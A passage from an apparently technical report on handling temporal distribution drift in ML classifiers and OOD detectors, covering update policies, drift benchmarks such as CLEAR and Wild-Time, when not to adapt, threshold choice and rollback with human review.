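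One tested method uses batch statistics and averages the predictions for each image and its mirror image. When images arrived one class after another, accuracy fell from 50.88% to 22.58%, and net batch harm was 32.41%. The method had worked well on the same data in other orders.

### A study of stability over nine years

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, measured how steadily a model performs from year to year. They predicted defaults on 1.35 million American loans, trained on loans from before 2010 and tested on nine yearly cohorts from 2010 to 2018. Their measure of *volatility* is

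$$V = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left(|A_t-A_{t-1}| + |C_t-C_{t-1}|\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the AUROC for separating defaults from repaid loans in year $t$, $C_t$ is the calibration error of the predicted probabilities, and $T = 9$.

The comparison covers four policies. The first never updates the model. The second refits the map from scores to probabilities every year, using the previous year's outcomes. The third retrains the model every year on the latest three years of data. The fourth measures drift in the inputs and does nothing if drift is small, recalibrates if it is moderate and calibration is poor, and retrains if it is large. Retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1.

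| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made it less stable, and resetting a threshold on a fixed schedule may carry the same risk. The drift-triggered policy, which updates only when drift is detected, achieved much of yearly retraining's AUROC gain with far fewer updates.

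The evidence for the policy's advantage in volatility is weak. Rahman and Tabassum say they chose its thresholds using results from the test years, taking the version with the lowest volatility within a cost limit from 23 distinct candidates, though they also say that the thresholds come from earlier data. The uncertainty ranges for all four policies overlap. The range for the model without updates, 0.033 to 0.078, excludes that model's own volatility of 0.0321, probably because the resampling shuffled the years and changed which ones were neighbours.

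The stated cost of 12 units is also unclear. One retraining and two recalibrations should add up to 7. The 12 may include the initial training, but every policy needed that, and the model without updates has a cost of 0.

Volatility counts improvements as well as declines. If AUROC rises from 0.64 to 0.66 and calibration error falls from 0.03 to 0.02, the year adds 0.03 to the sum. A useless model whose performance never changes scores zero, the best possible value. A second version counts only years in which performance got worse. By that version, yearly retraining was best, at 0.0138 compared with 0.0166 for drift-triggered updates. An operator who adapts this measure to false alarms and misses should use the second version and report it beside the averages.

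### Test data

CLEAR and the Wild-Time datasets contain real change over years. Lin and colleagues built CLEAR from photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Its classes are ten changing subjects, such as computers, cameras and buses, and a background class. Each of its ten labelled periods has 300 images per class. A simple classifier trained on the first period was 90% accurate on images from that period and 82% accurate on images from the last. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) divides a 100-class version of CLEAR into one task per year, each with about 109,000 images.

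Wild-Time has five datasets. Yearbook contains more than 33,000 school portraits, and the others contain satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. Yao and colleagues trained on Yearbook portraits from before 1970 and tested on later ones. Accuracy was 98.0% on held-out portraits from the training years and 79.5% on the later ones. Drift in Yearbook isn't steady, as accuracy was higher on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. The researchers chose datasets with clear, gradual losses over time, so typical drift may reduce accuracy less.

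Synthetic corruption streams, including the long Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark, let researchers set the severity and speed of change and compare methods on the same underlying images. However, the changes are often harsher than real drift.

None of these datasets provides a realistic rate of OOD inputs or natural OOD inputs recorded in the same place and period. (Wild-Time uses "OOD" for later data from the same classes, which this report calls drifted ID inputs.) Researchers therefore usually add images from another dataset, often until half the stream is OOD. The added images may differ in camera, date and compression as well as content, and a detector can use these recording differences to flag them without recognising that the object is new.

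CLEAR can partly solve this problem. A tester could leave one subject out of training and treat it as OOD, so that the unknown images change over the same years as the known ones. CLEAR's background class is less suitable because its images are probably easy to recognise as OOD, especially for detectors built on CLIP, the image-and-text model that T-QPM uses. Lin and colleagues chose those images because they had low CLIP similarity to all of the subjects.

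The best test data for a road camera come from that camera. Saving and labelling 20 random images a day gives 7,300 a year, of which about 73 are OOD if the OOD share is 1%. The operator can add images of other animals that reviewers confirm, as long as these are kept separate from the random sample, because they include only animals that the detector or an audit found.

### When not to adapt

Adaptation adds noise, so small changes aren't worth correcting. Jhawar and Wang show this with two equally common classes whose values follow normal distributions with means $-\mu$ and $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Drift moves both by $\delta$. A frozen classifier keeps its boundary at 0, while an adaptive one moves it to the mean of $n$ unlabelled inputs. Adapting helps only if the shift is larger than about

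$$\delta_c = \sqrt{\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{n}}$$

which is the standard error of that mean. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the limit is 0.56 for a batch of 16 and 0.28 for a batch of 64.

If only the class frequencies change, adapting does harm even with unlimited data. Suppose lorries have the higher values and their share rises from 50% to 60%. The mean rises to 0.4, so the adaptive boundary moves towards the lorries and misclassifies more of them. The best boundary is at −0.1.

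This model has a single feature, but leaving the network unchanged is often the right choice for real networks too. The frozen network was the best of the five choices in about half of the 675 CIFAR-100-C streams that Jhawar and Wang built.

A few labels can help the operator decide whether to use the adapted model on each batch. Zhang and colleagues used an adapted prediction only if it made fewer mistakes than the frozen one on three labelled images from the batch. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, always using the adapted prediction lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. Choosing with three labels, placed on images where the two models disagreed strongly, raised accuracy on the remaining images by 1.79 points. On another dataset, choosing this way reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.26 points to 0.35, so never adapting would still have been slightly better. The labelled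 images must also represent the batch, because if they favour the wrong model, adding more labels like them makes the wrong choice more certain.

If a camera takes 1,200 images a day and they are processed in batches of 64, three labels per batch comes to about 56 labels a day. Many operators would do better to use those labels to audit a random sample and set a new threshold.

### Choosing a method

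The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. This example uses the earlier score distributions, N(0,1) for ID and N(3,1) for OOD, and assumes that 1% of inputs are OOD. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold that minimizes expected loss is 2.26, which gives 1.2% false alarms and 23% misses. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 1.50 and both rates are about 7%. At 1,000 times, it is 0.73, with 23% false alarms and 1.2% misses.

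The table starts from the fault that the audit found. Its suggestions are first choices to test in a replay.

| Fault found | Labels available | Speed of drift | First choice | How costs change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurable harm | Random audit | Any | Don't adapt | Costly misses: audit more |
| Scores shifted, ranking intact | Confirmed ID inputs every week | Gradual | Sliding-window threshold | Costly misses: allow more false alarms |
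| Scores shifted, ranking intact | New ID inputs confirmed quickly | Abrupt | Discard old scores and start a new window | Costly misses: review everything until the new threshold is ready |
| Scores shifted, ranking intact | Single labels with little delay | Gradual | Adaptive conformal inference with small steps | Costly misses: raise the target false alarm rate |
| Scores shifted, ranking intact | None | Any | Keep the threshold and obtain a few labels | Costly false alarms: use recent unlabelled scores and expect more misses |
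| ID and OOD scores overlap | Confirmed inputs of both kinds | Gradual | New score or updated memory, then a new threshold | Costly misses: lower the threshold and add reviewers |
| ID and OOD scores overlap | Few or none | Abrupt | Test current batch statistics in an otherwise frozen detector | Costly misses: send more inputs to people |
| OOD inputs more common | Labels for flagged inputs | Any | Keep the threshold and add reviewers | Costly misses: lower the threshold |
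| New kind of OOD input | Confirmed examples | Any | Add them to the OOD memory or retrain the score | Costly misses: lower the threshold meanwhile |
| Classifier less accurate | Enough to retrain | Gradual | Retrain, then rebuild the memory and threshold | Costly naming errors: review uncertain classes |
| Classifier less accurate | Too few to retrain | Lasting new condition | Adapt with resets, and detect with a frozen copy | Costly naming errors: keep the frozen classifier until the replay shows a gain |

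### Rolling back and handing over

Before each update, the operator should save the weights, normalisation statistics, reference memory, score formula and threshold together. Restoring only the weights would leave a threshold and memory that were set for a different version of the network. After restoring an old version, the operator should check its threshold by scoring recent confirmed ID images, because drift may have made it stale.

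It is best to fix the conditions for a rollback in advance:

- The updated system does worse than the frozen baseline on the same labelled images.
- The false alarm rate or miss rate exceeds its agreed limit in two successive audits.
- The predicted classes narrow to a few while the frozen network still predicts a normal mixture.
- The share of flagged inputs falls almost to zero, which happened when ID inputs filled an OOD memory.
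- Harmful churn on the probe set exceeds anything in the replay.

For the first condition, only images that one system gets right and the other gets wrong matter. Suppose that among 200 images, the frozen baseline alone is right on 15 and the updated system alone is right on 4. If the two systems were equally good, the update would do at least this badly about 1% of the time. A daily test at this 1% level would still fail a harmless update about four times a year, so the operator should confirm a failure with a second sample before rolling back.

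A rollback doesn't repair a detector that drift has damaged, so people may have to take over some of its decisions. They should review the flagged inputs, those with scores just below the threshold, and those on which the frozen and adapted classifiers disagree. There must be enough reviewers for bad days. On an ordinary day with 1,188 vehicles, a false alarm rate of 5% produces about 60 false alarms, but if overnight snow raises the rate to 26%, there are about 309. If reviewers can handle only 150, the operator needs a cautious rule for the rest, such as recording the object as "unknown" and keeping the image until someone can check it.
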